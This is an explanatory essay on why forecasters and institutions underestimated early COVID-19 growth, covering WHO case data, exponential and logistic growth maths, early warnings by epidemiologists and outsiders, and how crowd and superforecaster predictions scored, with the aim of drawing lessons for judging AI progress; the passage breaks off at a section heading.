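# Why Forecasters and Institutions Missed the Early COVID-19 Surge, and What It Teaches People Who Watch AI Progress

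## The first ten weeks of the outbreak, and how exponential growth works

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by SARS-CoV-2, a coronavirus that doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan first encountered in December 2019. It became a pandemic in under three months. By 28 April 2021, the world had confirmed 148 million infections and more than three million deaths, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a review of the international response by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Two former national leaders, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, led the panel.

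In January and February 2020, most forecasters, governments, investors and newspapers expected a far smaller outbreak than the one that followed. Their mistake interests people outside public health, including those who follow artificial intelligence (AI). Some measures of what AI systems can do have also grown by repeated doubling, and anyone watching them has to judge exponential growth from early, unimpressive numbers.

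### From 27 cases to a pandemic

On 31 December 2019 the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of them the same day by three separate routes, including an enquiry from Taiwan's disease control centre. The genome of the virus became public on 11 January. Two days later Thailand reported the first case outside China, in a woman who had travelled from Wuhan on 8 January.

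Nobody outside Wuhan yet knew whether the virus passed readily from person to person. On 14 January WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of such spread, but at a press briefing the same day it called limited spread "certainly possible" (WHO, 2020). On 20 January Chinese health experts confirmed on national television that people were infecting one another and that health workers were among the sick. The authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January, with 830 cases and 25 deaths on record.

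WHO's highest formal alarm in 2020 was the Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), which its Director-General declares after consulting a committee of outside experts. The committee split evenly on 23 January. It met again on 30 January, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency that day. At that point, 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 cases and no deaths.

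Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when 114 countries had reported more than 118,000 cases. The word carried no legal weight, since the International Health Regulations, under which WHO declares a PHEIC, do not use it. In the same speech, he said that cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks (WHO, 2020), which is more informative about the epidemic than the total.

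WHO published the counts behind these statements in a daily bulletin. Its issue for 30 January was WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020), and from February, once the disease had a name, the bulletin became WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). Four issues, about two weeks apart, trace the whole period after the declaration:

| Date (2020) | China | Outside China | Worldwide |
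|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 7,736 | 82 | 7,818 |
| 13 February | 46,550 | 447 | 46,997 |
| 26 February | 78,191 | 2,918 | 81,109 |
| 11 March | 80,955 | 37,364 | 118,319 |

(The bulletin closed at ten in the morning, which is why it has 82 cases outside China on 30 January and the declaration later that day has 98.)

Outside China, the case count multiplied by about 5.5 in the first two weeks, 6.5 in the next two and 12.8 in the last two. The worldwide total, in the right-hand column, rose sixfold in the first two weeks, by less than three quarters in the next two and by less than half in the last two. On its own, that total made the outbreak look like it was slowing. China's large and nearly static count hid the growth elsewhere until 26 February, when, as WHO noted, the rest of the world for the first time reported more new cases in a day than China did, 459 against 412. By 11 March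 the daily figures were 4,589 outside China and 31 in China.

All these numbers are reported cases, which fell well short of infections. They are what a forecaster could see at the time.

### Reproduction number, growth rate and doubling time

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects, on average, more than one other, and should die out when that average is below one. The basic reproduction number, R₀ (pronounced "R naught"), is the average when nobody is immune and nothing is done to stop the spread. It depends on how long a person stays infectious, how often that person has contact with others, and how likely each contact is to transmit the infection.

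Two of those depend on the virus and one depends largely on how people live, so R₀ is not a fixed property of a virus. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. The textbook range is 12 to 18, based on data collected decades ago. They also warn against reading R₀ as a speed, because it counts the new cases each case causes, whether those appear tomorrow or in three months.

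Speed comes from the growth rate. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase at each moment is proportional to its size at that moment. If it starts at N₀ and grows at rate r per day, then after t days it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time D, which is how long the quantity takes to double, follows from the rate, and the same curve can then be written in powers of two:

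D = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D)

To calculate a doubling time from R₀, a modeller also needs the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If every generation interval equals the mean, T, then R₀ = e^(rT), where r is the exponential growth rate. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026), a study of two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, uses this form. The doubling time is then D = T × ln 2 / ln R₀. For example, with an R₀ of 2.5, cases double every 3.8 days if the generation interval is five days, and every 7.6 days if it is ten. After a month, the faster epidemic is about fifteen times the size of the slower one, even though both have the same R₀.

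Researchers can also estimate the doubling time from case counts, without estimating R₀. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, so they can fit a line to the logarithms of the daily counts, and its slope is the growth rate. *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt* (2021) describes this method for Italian COVID-19 data. With only two counts, a rougher estimate is the number of days between them divided by the number of times the count doubled. The 13-fold rise that Tedros reported is 3.7 doublings in 14 days, or one every 3.8 days.

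The same calculation for the earlier rows of the table gives a doubling time of 5.7 days from 30 January to 13 February and 4.8 days from then to 26 February, so the reported doubling time outside China was shortening. This doesn't necessarily mean the virus was spreading faster, because counts also depend on who gets tested, and at first many countries tested only people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan. Single clusters also distort small totals. The 2,918 cases on 26 February include 691 from one cruise ship, the Diamond Princess, which had only 696 two weeks later. Without the ship, the doubling time for those two weeks falls to about three and a half days.

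The worldwide count of confirmed cases had grown even faster in January. WHO's slide deck *Novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) shows it rising from 282 to 7,818 over the first ten daily bulletins, an average doubling time of under two days. But on 30 January China also listed 12,167 suspected cases, more than it had confirmed, so the confirmed count depended on how quickly laboratories worked as well as how quickly people fell ill.

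### A worked example

Suppose a country has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days, a little faster than the reported pace outside China in early March. There are 200 cases after one doubling, 3,200 after five (day 15), 102,400 after ten (day 30), and 204,800 after eleven (day 33).

The daily growth rate is 0.231 throughout, so cases rise by about 26% each day. Yet on day 15, nearly halfway through the period, the country has under 2% of the cases it will have at the end, and half of the final total arrives in the last three days. Confirmed cases worldwide followed a similar pattern, taking over three months to reach the first 100,000 and 12 days to add the next 100,000, according to WHO's bulletin of 19 March.

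The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over the same 33 days, doubling every four days gives about 30,400 cases, and doubling every five days gives about 9,700. A forecaster in February 2020 who assumed a doubling time of five days when it was really three would have been wrong about early March by a factor of about twenty, even with correct arithmetic.

### Growth that levels off

No epidemic grows exponentially for long, because it uses up the people it can infect. The simplest description of growth with a limit is the logistic curve. It adds one term to exponential growth, a brake that tightens as the quantity N nears a ceiling K:

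rate of increase = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

While N is tiny beside K, the bracket in the upper formula is almost exactly 1 and the growth is exponential for all practical purposes. When N reaches K the bracket is zero and growth stops. Here is the worked example again, once without a limit and once with a ceiling of one million cases:

| Day | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
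|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 3,190 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 92,900 |
| 33 | 204,800 | 170,000 |
| 45 | 3,276,800 | 766,200 |
| 60 | 104,857,600 | 990,600 |

On day 15 the two curves differ by ten cases out of 3,200, far less than the error in any real count, so a forecaster with two weeks of data cannot tell where the ceiling is. Someone who says on day 15 that "this will level off" is certainly right, but hasn't said whether that will happen at ten thousand cases or ten million.

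What is known about the ceiling has to come from how the process works. For epidemics the standard starting point is the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write the change in the number of infectious people, I, as

dI/dt = (R₀ × S/N − 1) × γ × I

where S is the number still susceptible, N here is the whole population and γ (gamma) is the rate at which people recover. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, the bracket is constant, and infections grow exponentially. As S falls the bracket shrinks. It reaches zero when the susceptible share is 1/R₀, which for an R₀ of 2.5 is 40%, and from then on the number of infectious people declines. The epidemic ends before it has reached everybody: with that R₀ and no countermeasures, about 11% of people escape infection altogether. The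 running total of infections traces an S-shape much like the logistic curve, though the two are not mathematically identical.

China's count levelled off because the lockdown and related measures cut the contacts through which the virus spread, not because the virus had run out of people to infect. On 11 March Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had 67,773 confirmed cases in a population of 59 million, or roughly one person in 900. Most people would still have been susceptible even if the true number of infections was many times higher. The count would stay level only while the measures lasted, and it could not show where the curve would flatten in a country that had not taken them.

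### Two meanings of "inflection point"

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve's growth stops speeding up and starts slowing, or the reverse. A pure exponential has none, because its growth always speeds up. A logistic curve has one, at half its ceiling, where growth starts to slow. In the example above, that happens at 500,000 cases, on about day 40.

People commonly use the phrase to mean nearly the opposite, the moment when a trend becomes visibly fast. That moment depends on the scale of the chart. The worked example seems to take off somewhere after day 20 on a chart whose axis runs to 200,000 cases, but before day 10 on one that stops at 2,000. On a logarithmic axis, the line is straight and never takes off.

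Most of what people missed in February 2020 was ordinary exponential growth. The number of cases outside China stood at 82 at the end of January and then multiplied several times over every two weeks. The growth became visible in early March because the number had become large enough to notice, not because a new event had set it off.

The worldwide total is a partial exception, since its curve did have an inflection point, where it stopped flattening and began to steepen. By WHO's count, daily new cases worldwide fell from 1,826 on 13 February to 871 on 26 February, then climbed to 4,620 on 11 March. The total combined China's epidemic, which was levelling off, with many younger ones that were growing exponentially, and it turned upward when the younger ones overtook China's. Separate curves for China and for everywhere else would have shown the growth weeks earlier.

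### Wrong forecasts and wrong actions

A forecast probability is how likely a person thinks an event is, from 0 to 100%. The event must be one that will clearly either happen or not by a set date, such as "WHO will report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March". One outcome rarely shows whether the probability was right, since an event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. Many forecasts together can show whether a person is well calibrated, meaning that about a tenth of the things they call 10% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. The best-known people with such a record are the superforecasters, the most accurate participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

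Calibration helps show whether the forecasts of early 2020 were wrong, but judging the actions also requires weighing costs. A health minister at the end of January might have put the chance of a severe pandemic at 10%. If buying masks and test kits at once would cost one unit of money and save fifty in a pandemic, the expected saving would be five units, so buying them would be the right decision even if the virus later fizzled out. A minister who gave the same 10% estimate but chose to wait would have made a bad decision without making a forecasting error.

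The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found both faults in February 2020, which it called the "lost month". It concluded that most countries underestimated the threat, and that while the consequences were uncertain, waiting seemed to them less damaging than acting. The panel conceded that it judged with the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight matters more in judging the forecasts than in judging the decision to wait, because a government could see what it would lose by being unprepared for a pandemic without believing that one was likely.

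## Who warned early, and who did not

The first people to expect a pandemic were mostly infectious disease specialists, and they told each other before they told the public. Most of them forecast that the virus would spread, but that didn't mean they expected it to kill many people. Swine flu went round the world in 2009 and killed fewer people than seasonal flu normally does. In late January 2020 there was good evidence that the new virus passed easily between people but poor evidence on how many of those infected would die, so many of the best-informed observers were confident about the spread and openly unsure about the deaths.

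### Epidemic modellers

Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published its first estimate on 17 January, when China had confirmed fewer than 100 cases. Three people had tested positive abroad, two in Thailand and one in Japan. *Report 1* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020) estimated from flight and population data that an infected person in Wuhan had a 1 in 574 chance of travelling overseas before seeking medical care. Three cases abroad therefore implied 3 × 574, or about 1,700, cases in the city.

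The group's next warning, *Report 3* (Imai, Cori and colleagues, 2020), came on 25 January and estimated that each case had infected 2.6 others on average, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 3.5. It said that control measures would have to block well over 60% of transmission to work, and that it was unclear whether China could contain the outbreak. It gave no fatality rate. WHO and several governments had been receiving versions of the analysis since 22 January, and The BMJ's *Mild but infectious cases may make it hard to control outbreak* (2020) reported it to doctors on 28 January.

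Ferguson went further in interviews. Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2020), a report from late January, says he told The Guardian that as many as 100,000 people might already be infected, when 2,000 cases had been confirmed, and that he doubted China could control the virus. The 100,000 figure was an upper guess, as his team's published estimate at the time was 4,000 cases in Wuhan by 18 January.

On 31 January The Lancet published a modelling study by Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung of the University of Hong Kong. They estimated that R₀ was 2.68 and that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had been infected by 25 January. Boseley reported in *Coronavirus 'could infect 60% of global population if unchecked'* that they also thought outbreaks in other Chinese cities were growing exponentially, one to two weeks behind Wuhan. Gabriel Leung told Boseley that an R₀ of about 2.5 implied that 60% to 80%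 of people would catch the virus if it spread unchecked. Other scientists were wary of such projections. The Science Media Centre (2020), a British press office that collects expert comment, quoted one who thought accurate prediction very difficult so early in an epidemic.

By 10 February, SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers advising the British government, was discussing how long national epidemics would last. It expected each one to last longer than a typical flu pandemic (SPI-M-O, 2020).

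### What specialists told each other

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that a report from Wuhan's health authority had alarmed him on about 8 January 2020. On 21 January he wrote to Jeremy Farrar, director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that he saw "a very significant likelihood of this going global". Farrar (2020) replied that it would, and that it probably already had.

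Farrar had been less worried at the start of the month. George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre, had assured him that the illness wasn't SARS, the related coronavirus that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. On 3 January Farrar passed this on to two senior colleagues and told them that Wellcome had nothing to do for the moment. He later described these weeks in the memoir chapter *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know*.

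Farrar changed his mind because of new evidence. On 18 January Thijs Kuiken, a Dutch pathologist reviewing a paper for The Lancet, contacted him in distress. The paper described a family of six from Shenzhen who had visited Wuhan. Five had the virus, including one with no symptoms, although none of them had been to an animal market. Kuiken had promised the journal confidentiality, but he sent a summary to WHO the next day. By 20 January Farrar was telling colleagues that his best guess was extensive spread, with mostly mild infections and severe disease in some patients who were already ill.

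At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January, Farrar told reporters to expect many more cases in China and elsewhere. Two days later he emailed a few colleagues that China could not contain the virus and that it would become a global pandemic "of uncertain severity". He added that since the influenza of 1918 no outbreak had turned out quite as bad as it first appeared.

The most specific of these private warnings came from Woolhouse on 25 January. He took two figures that WHO had just published, an R₀ of 2 and a case fatality rate (the share of known cases who die) of 4%, and concluded that almost half the people in Britain would catch the virus within about a year, the number of deaths would at least double, and the health system would be overwhelmed. Half of 67 million people is about 33 million, and 4% of that is 1.3 million deaths, in a country where about 600,000 people die in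 an ordinary year. Woolhouse said that this was not a worst case, and that his undergraduates could do the sum on a pocket calculator.

Ferguson (2020) answered "Fully agree". He and Farrar had said the same the night before to Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, the government's chief scientific and medical advisers. In another message that morning, Woolhouse (2020) told Farrar he was "really very worried" and hoped serious preparation was going on behind the official description of the risk as "low".

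Woolhouse's fatality rate was about four times too high. He told the Inquiry that the figure eventually fell to about 1%, because many mild infections had gone uncounted. He had suspected this when he wrote the email, and had asked for a better estimate as fast as possible.

Between 21 and 31 January he also wrote several times to Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer. On 26 January he described three scenarios: containment, something not much worse than a bad flu season, and the disaster he had calculated the day before. On 31 January he told her that hospitals could be overwhelmed within two to three months of an epidemic taking off. He stressed that this was a possibility, not a prediction, and gave no probability.

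Whitty did give a probability at an emergency meeting on 29 January. According to the minutes, he put a 10% chance on the "reasonable worst case", the most severe outcome that planners prepare for. When the Inquiry's counsel asked Woolhouse about that figure, he said he would have called a pandemic of some kind far more likely than 10%. He still declined to give a number, arguing that he could be entirely confident the government should pay attention without being confident of what would happen. That's a fair defence of the warning, but it left Calderwood to guess how likely Woolhouse thought the disaster was.

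In the United States, Carter Mecher, a doctor who had worked on pandemic planning under President George W. Bush, wrote to a circle of officials, doctors and company executives whose exchanges later became known as the "Red Dawn" emails. According to Farrar's memoir, Mecher wrote on 22 January that the virus was taking off faster than SARS. The next day he listed cases and deaths from outbreak bulletins and blogs in a spreadsheet, and concluded that it would not be possible to outrun the virus. He was already proposing the kind of layered restrictions that many countries later adopted.

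### The same debate in the newspapers

The public could read much of this within days. In late January, Scientific American's *Experts Warn of Possible Sustained Global Spread of New Coronavirus* (2020) reported that some specialists thought containment might no longer be feasible. The clearest early public warning was Donald G. McNeil's *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say* (2020), which The New York Times published on 2 February. Anthony Fauci, director of the US infectious disease institute, told McNeil that the virus "almost certainly is going to be a pandemic". Thomas Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), thought containment increasingly unlikely. Peter Piot, director of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, noted that even 1% mortality would mean 10,000 deaths in every million people.

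None of them claimed to know how deadly the pandemic would be. Fauci said he didn't know whether it would be catastrophic, and recalled that talk of "Armageddon" in Mexico in 2009 had proved exaggerated. McNeil defined a pandemic as an epidemic on two or more continents, regardless of severity.

Two experts in the article were more hopeful. Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, saw evidence that the world could still contain the virus. William Schaffner of Vanderbilt University thought it was unlikely to spread widely in countries with alert health systems, because American doctors would ask every feverish patient about travel to China and isolate anyone who said yes.

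Schaffner's plan could work only if people passed on the virus mainly after they felt ill, and if the infected had links to China. SARS had met the first condition, which is why isolating the sick stopped it in 2003. Experts who expected containment and those who expected a pandemic often disagreed about whether the new virus met it too. Farrar already believed that it did not, Woolhouse told the Inquiry that he hadn't known at the time, and Fauci told McNeil that people without symptoms do not normally drive epidemics. McNeil's article also reported a European estimate that 75% of infected travellers from China would still be incubating the virus when they landed, so airport checks would miss them.

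*Will Coronavirus Snowball Into A Pandemic?*, an early-February digest of press coverage from KFF Health News, reported that many scientists expected the outbreak to grow but thought it might fade in the summer, as seasonal infections do.

### Reassurance, and what the public thought

The commonest reassurance was a comparison with flu. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, gave a friend that answer on 4 February, two minutes after she asked what he made of the new virus. The risk from ordinary flu was much greater for now, he wrote, but the outbreak was worth watching. He published the exchange on 30 March as an apology, after both her parents had fallen ill with COVID-19. In Aaronson, in *On “armchair epidemiology”*|

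Aaronson apologized in a blog post for a reply that had compared the new virus to flu. He called the reply strictly correct but regretted it anyway. Flu was killing far more people that week, but the comparison was useless as a forecast because it left out how fast the new virus was spreading. Aaronson also blamed Vox, The Washington Post and the CDC for reassuring their readers.

On 28 January, The BMJ quoted researchers at King's College London who warned that the lockdown in China would have psychological effects and urged care to avoid overblown fears. They added that journalists often assume people are panicking on little evidence. They were commenting on how people react to outbreaks and made no forecast about the virus.

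The public was less complacent than this suggests, though many people who recognised a serious threat expected it to affect others. In a Morning Consult poll on 24 to 26 January, 37% of Americans were very concerned about the virus spreading in their country. In an Ipsos poll of Canadians on 27 and 28 January, 49% saw a threat to the world, 30% a threat to Canada and 16% a threat to themselves and their families.

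### Warnings from outsiders

The most precise early warning from a non-specialist came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A post in late January put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2%. Its author argued that the virus had the features scientists expected of a catastrophic pathogen: it spread before symptoms, few people were immune, there was no treatment, and the death rate was low but significant. No recent outbreak shared all of these features, so the mild outcomes of SARS and swine flu were weak evidence that this one would be mild too. Much of the post's evidence came from specialists, including Imperial's estimate of R₀ and Ferguson's figure of 100,000 infections, and the author added a simple curve fitted to China's case counts.

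Deaths stayed far below 50 million, but that doesn't refute a forecast that gave 50 million deaths a chance of slightly over 2%. The number was useful because people could tell from it how worried to be, which they could not from Woolhouse's emails. Readers of the post disagreed about the forecast. One offered to bet up to $100, at even odds, that confirmed deaths would not pass 10,000 by the end of 2020. He found a taker on 30 January, and within about a week he thought he would probably lose.

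Stéphane Bancel, chief executive of the vaccine company Moderna, changed his mind at Davos after talking to Farrar and looking up the flights out of Wuhan. He cancelled a business trip and flew to Washington to arrange vaccine trials. This account is Bancel's recollection, reported in Farrar's memoir, but his travel and the trials are consistent with it.

Aaronson's post lists other outsiders he thought had been right, including the technology investors Balaji Srinivasan and Paul Graham and the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote the list at the end of March and gave no dates or quotations, so it doesn't show who spoke first.

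### Was LessWrong early?

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning well, founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some of its members say that the community recognized the pandemic early, and some people cite this as a reason to trust its views on other subjects, including the dangers of AI. Readers can check the claim about the pandemic against the forum's dated posts.

Its oldest post tagged COVID-19 appeared after masks had sold out at shops in several North American cities in January. The author, a self-described "prepper", was cautious and recommended vitamins. The next post came on 5 February, three days after McNeil's article, and posts did not sound very worried until the second half of the month. The best-known call to prepare was posted there on 28 February, a day after it first appeared on a blog. By then the CDC had told Americans that spread in their country was a question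 of when (25 February), San Francisco had declared an emergency (the same day), Canada's health minister had advised people to stockpile food and medicine (26 February), and share prices had been falling for more than a week.

Defenders of the community point out that Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, later credited rationalist bloggers with persuading him that Britain had to change its policy, so their argument can't have been obvious to everyone. But Ferguson and Farrar had warned the government's chief advisers on 24 January, about five weeks before the blog post, and on 14 March more than 200 scientists were still publicly demanding tougher measures. Cummings's account is better evidence that he read the bloggers than that they were the first to warn.

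Others point out that forum posts don't show what people did privately. Some members reportedly decided in advance whom they wanted to be locked down with, and one recalls arguing with his parents about wearing masks at an airport when official advice was against it. These are memories, and nobody has compared them with what similar people outside the community did. The post about 50 million deaths is stronger evidence. A search of LessWrong alone would miss it because it appeared on a neighbouring forum with many of the same readers.

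Gregory Lewis, a medically trained biosecurity researcher in the effective altruism movement, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2020 that many effective altruists had been comfortably ahead of most people, especially other non-experts. He also thought that much of their discussion was overconfident and weeks behind the British government's scientific advisers.

On his blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared the tweets of Imperial's group and Hanson from 1 January to 14 February. Imperial's group was posting about the virus before 20 January, and he found nothing about it from Hanson until after that date. In early February Hanson correctly predicted that the virus would spread widely, but Barak judged that until 13 February Hanson's tweets contained nothing a reader couldn't have learned from the experts. On 14 February Hanson proposed something new, deliberately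 infecting volunteers under controlled conditions.

Barak planned to cover more people but ran out of time, so his comparison has only one expert group, Imperial, and one contrarian, Hanson. Imperial was among the earliest expert groups to warn. If Barak had picked Schaffner instead of Imperial, Hanson would have come out ahead by early February.

### Survivorship

David Karger, a reader of Aaronson's post, asked how many of the unconventional voices had been wrong. With enough people guessing, some will be right by luck, and those are the ones people remember. Judging the whole group by them is survivorship bias.

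Suppose that 50 commentators warn about every new disease, whatever the evidence. Another 20 are skilled, and warn about 80% of real pandemics and 10% of false scares. When a real pandemic comes, all 50 of the habitual alarmists are right, along with 16 of the skilled commentators. Someone who then decides to trust the people who were right is trusting a group that is about three-quarters habitual alarmists.

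Track records from earlier scares separate the two groups. If three previous outbreaks fizzled, the habitual alarmists were wrong about all three, while each skilled commentator had a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of raising no false alarm. About 12 of the 16 skilled commentators would then have a clean record, compared with none of the 50 alarmists.

Aaronson answered that people who had been right still deserved more trust, especially if they were right about the details and for the right reasons. That is sound, since a lucky guess rarely gets the mechanism right too. He also proposed multiplying the usual adjustment in trust by a thousand because so much had been at stake. But high stakes only make it more important to find good forecasters. They don't make one success better evidence of skill.

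People also misremember early warnings. A commenter on Barak's blog recalled that Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist on risk, had published a warning around 5 January. The earliest thing Barak could find was a note of 26 January, which he thought was so general that it could have been about SARS or swine flu.

### The order of the warnings

| Date (2020) | Who | Public or private | What they expected |
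|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Farrar and Woolhouse | Private | Global spread |
| 23 January | Mecher | Private | No chance of outrunning the virus |
| 25 January | Imperial College | Public | R₀ of 2.6, containment in doubt |
| Late January | Effective altruist post | Public | Over 2% chance of 50 million deaths |
| 2 February | Fauci, Frieden and Piot | Public | Pandemic likely, severity unknown |
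| 25 February | CDC | Public | Spread in the United States |
| 28 February | LessWrong's best-known warning | Public | Readers should prepare |

The dates are fairly strong evidence that by 21 to 25 January a few specialists already expected global spread. Their reasons, rapid transmission and infection without obvious symptoms, turned out to be correct. The dates do not show that experts as a group were early, because Ryan and Schaffner were still hopeful in February and the surviving emails come mostly from people who were worried enough to write them.

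The best outsiders read these specialists' estimates and took them seriously, which put them days behind the specialists and weeks ahead of most institutions. Judging by its public posts, LessWrong as a whole was not early, although a few people close to it were. For someone without training in epidemiology, the useful skill in late January was noticing that Imperial's figures and the official assessment of "low" risk could not both be a good guide to the next two months.

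## What the scored forecasts and surveys show

Few of the people who warned in January and February gave a probability, so most of their warnings can't be scored. Figures that can be checked against events came from forecasting websites, which collected them from volunteers and superforecasters, and from surveys of disease modellers in the United States and a broader set of experts in Britain. Some commentators also read daily share prices as a forecast.

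A numerical forecast can be wrong in its centre, its width, or both. The centre is the forecaster's middle estimate, usually a median, which should be as likely to prove too high as too low. The width is the range of outcomes the forecaster considers plausible. If 120,000 cases occur, a forecaster who expected 20,000 but allowed for 150,000 had a poor centre, but still told a hospital manager something useful. If the same forecaster had ruled out anything above 40,000, the width would have been wrong too.

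### The superforecasters' 3%

On 28 January Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments, opened a question on its public website about how many cases WHO would have reported by 20 March. The latest total was 2,798. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported...* (2020) records that 831 people divided their probability among five ranges, from "less than 10,000" to "more than 200,000". WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March, a day before the deadline.

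The best-known forecasts of that total came from Good Judgment's professional superforecasters. They had finished in the top 1% to 2% of the original tournaments or, more recently, among the few best performers on the public site, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later commissioned COVID-19 forecasts from them. On 20 February they put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at 3%. Two weeks later they saw no reason to revise it, according to *New blog*, a notice from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk.

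In early March, superforecasters were 96% sure that the case total would land between 100,000 and 200,000. By 13 March they had cut that to 86% and raised the chance of more than 200,000 to 13%, according to *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), from the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. They reasoned partly by adding a roughly constant number of new cases for each remaining day. The total passed 200,000 on 19 March.

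Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score. In its simplest form, the score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecast of 3% for an event that happened scores (1 − 0.03)², or 0.94, and a forecast of 13% scores 0.76. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

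The miss is evidence against the 3% forecast, because the outcome was ten times as likely if the true chance was 30% as if it was 3%. But one bad score doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, and writers picked out this forecast because it failed, without counting the same people's successes.

The news at the time makes the forecast easier to understand. On 13 February, Cortez (2020) reported in Fortune that new cases in China appeared to have declined since a peak on 4 February, and China then accounted for nearly all the world's cases.

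In late February, a total of 100,000 to 200,000 cases by 20 March was still a reasonable best guess, but the superforecasters were far too sure of it. If cases outside China had kept doubling every 4.8 days, as they did in the two weeks to 26 February, they would have reached about 81,000 by 20 March. With China's count nearly flat, the worldwide total would have been about 160,000. A doubling time of 4.3 days would have brought it to 200,000. A forecaster who was 96% sure the total would stay below that was in effect claiming to know the doubling time to within half a day. Over the next two weeks, it was 3.8 days.

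### Scales that hid the answer

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community forecast, which on many questions it shows as a median and the range that holds the middle half of the probability. The question's writer sets the scale, and in January 2020 the scales were too short.

Metaculus' question of 19 January, *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will be...* (2020), asked about infections before 2021 on a scale that stopped at 100,000. That limit was about 350 times the 282 confirmed cases in WHO's first bulletin that week, or only eight and a half doublings. When the question closed on 10 February, its 73 forecasters had put 78.9% of their probability above the top of the scale. The site displayed their median as 100,000, so readers could not tell whether they expected 200,000 infections or two billion.

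Metaculus opened a replacement question on 27 January with a scale from 50,000 to one billion infections. Early on, forecasters gave about a 7% chance that the answer would exceed one billion. When Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before...* (2020) closed on 28 March, its 330 forecasters had a median of 331 million and gave a 28.8% chance of more than one billion. The answer again exceeded the top of the scale. The final median shows little foresight, because by late March everybody knew there was a pandemic.

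Good Judgment's public site had the same trouble. On 21 February it opened the question *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World...* (Good Judgment Open, 2020), about the toll by 1 June. The highest range was "more than 5,500", less than one and a half doublings from the 2,009 deaths WHO had counted two days earlier. The toll reached that range by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline. Another question (Good Judgment Open, 2020) offered four periods in which deaths might pass the 774 from SARS, the last starting in mid-May. Deaths passed that number on 9 February, in the earliest period.

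A short scale loses information, because a person who expects slightly more than the maximum gives the same answer as a person who expects a catastrophe. It may also influence forecasters, who could reasonably take the ends of the scale as a hint about what sensible people consider possible. Nobody ran the same question with two different scales in early 2020, so the size of this influence is unknown.

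Deaths were the exception. The scale ran from 200 to 100 million, and the forecasters themselves were far off. By early February their median had risen from about 3,500 to only slightly over 10,000, fewer deaths than in a normal flu season. Early forecasters also put a 2% to 3% chance on more than 100 million deaths, which would be worse than the 1918 pandemic.

The final median forecast in Metaculus' *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel...* (2020) was 2.04 million deaths, with the middle half of the probability between 1.52 and 2.91 million. Metaculus resolved the question at 5.08 million. That is more than the world's confirmed deaths four months after the end of 2020, so it must include deaths that countries never reported. Forecasters who had confirmed deaths in mind were predicting a smaller number. Still, the question stayed open until 1 November, ten months into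 the year, and even the top of that middle range was more than two million too low.

The crowd did better over short periods. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China will be...* (2020) concerned the count on 2 March. The final median of 83 forecasters was 7,850, which was 14% below the actual count of about 9,170. The actual count fell within the middle half, which ran from 6,380 to 9,450.

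The final forecast came only a day or so before the answer, though. Metaculus also scores the crowd over the whole life of a question, relative to a forecast spread evenly along the scale. Here the crowd scored −13.9, slightly worse than the even spread. The forecasters had not anticipated the epidemic when the question opened on 7 February, but they had caught up with it by the end of the month.

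### Thirteen weeks of expert surveys

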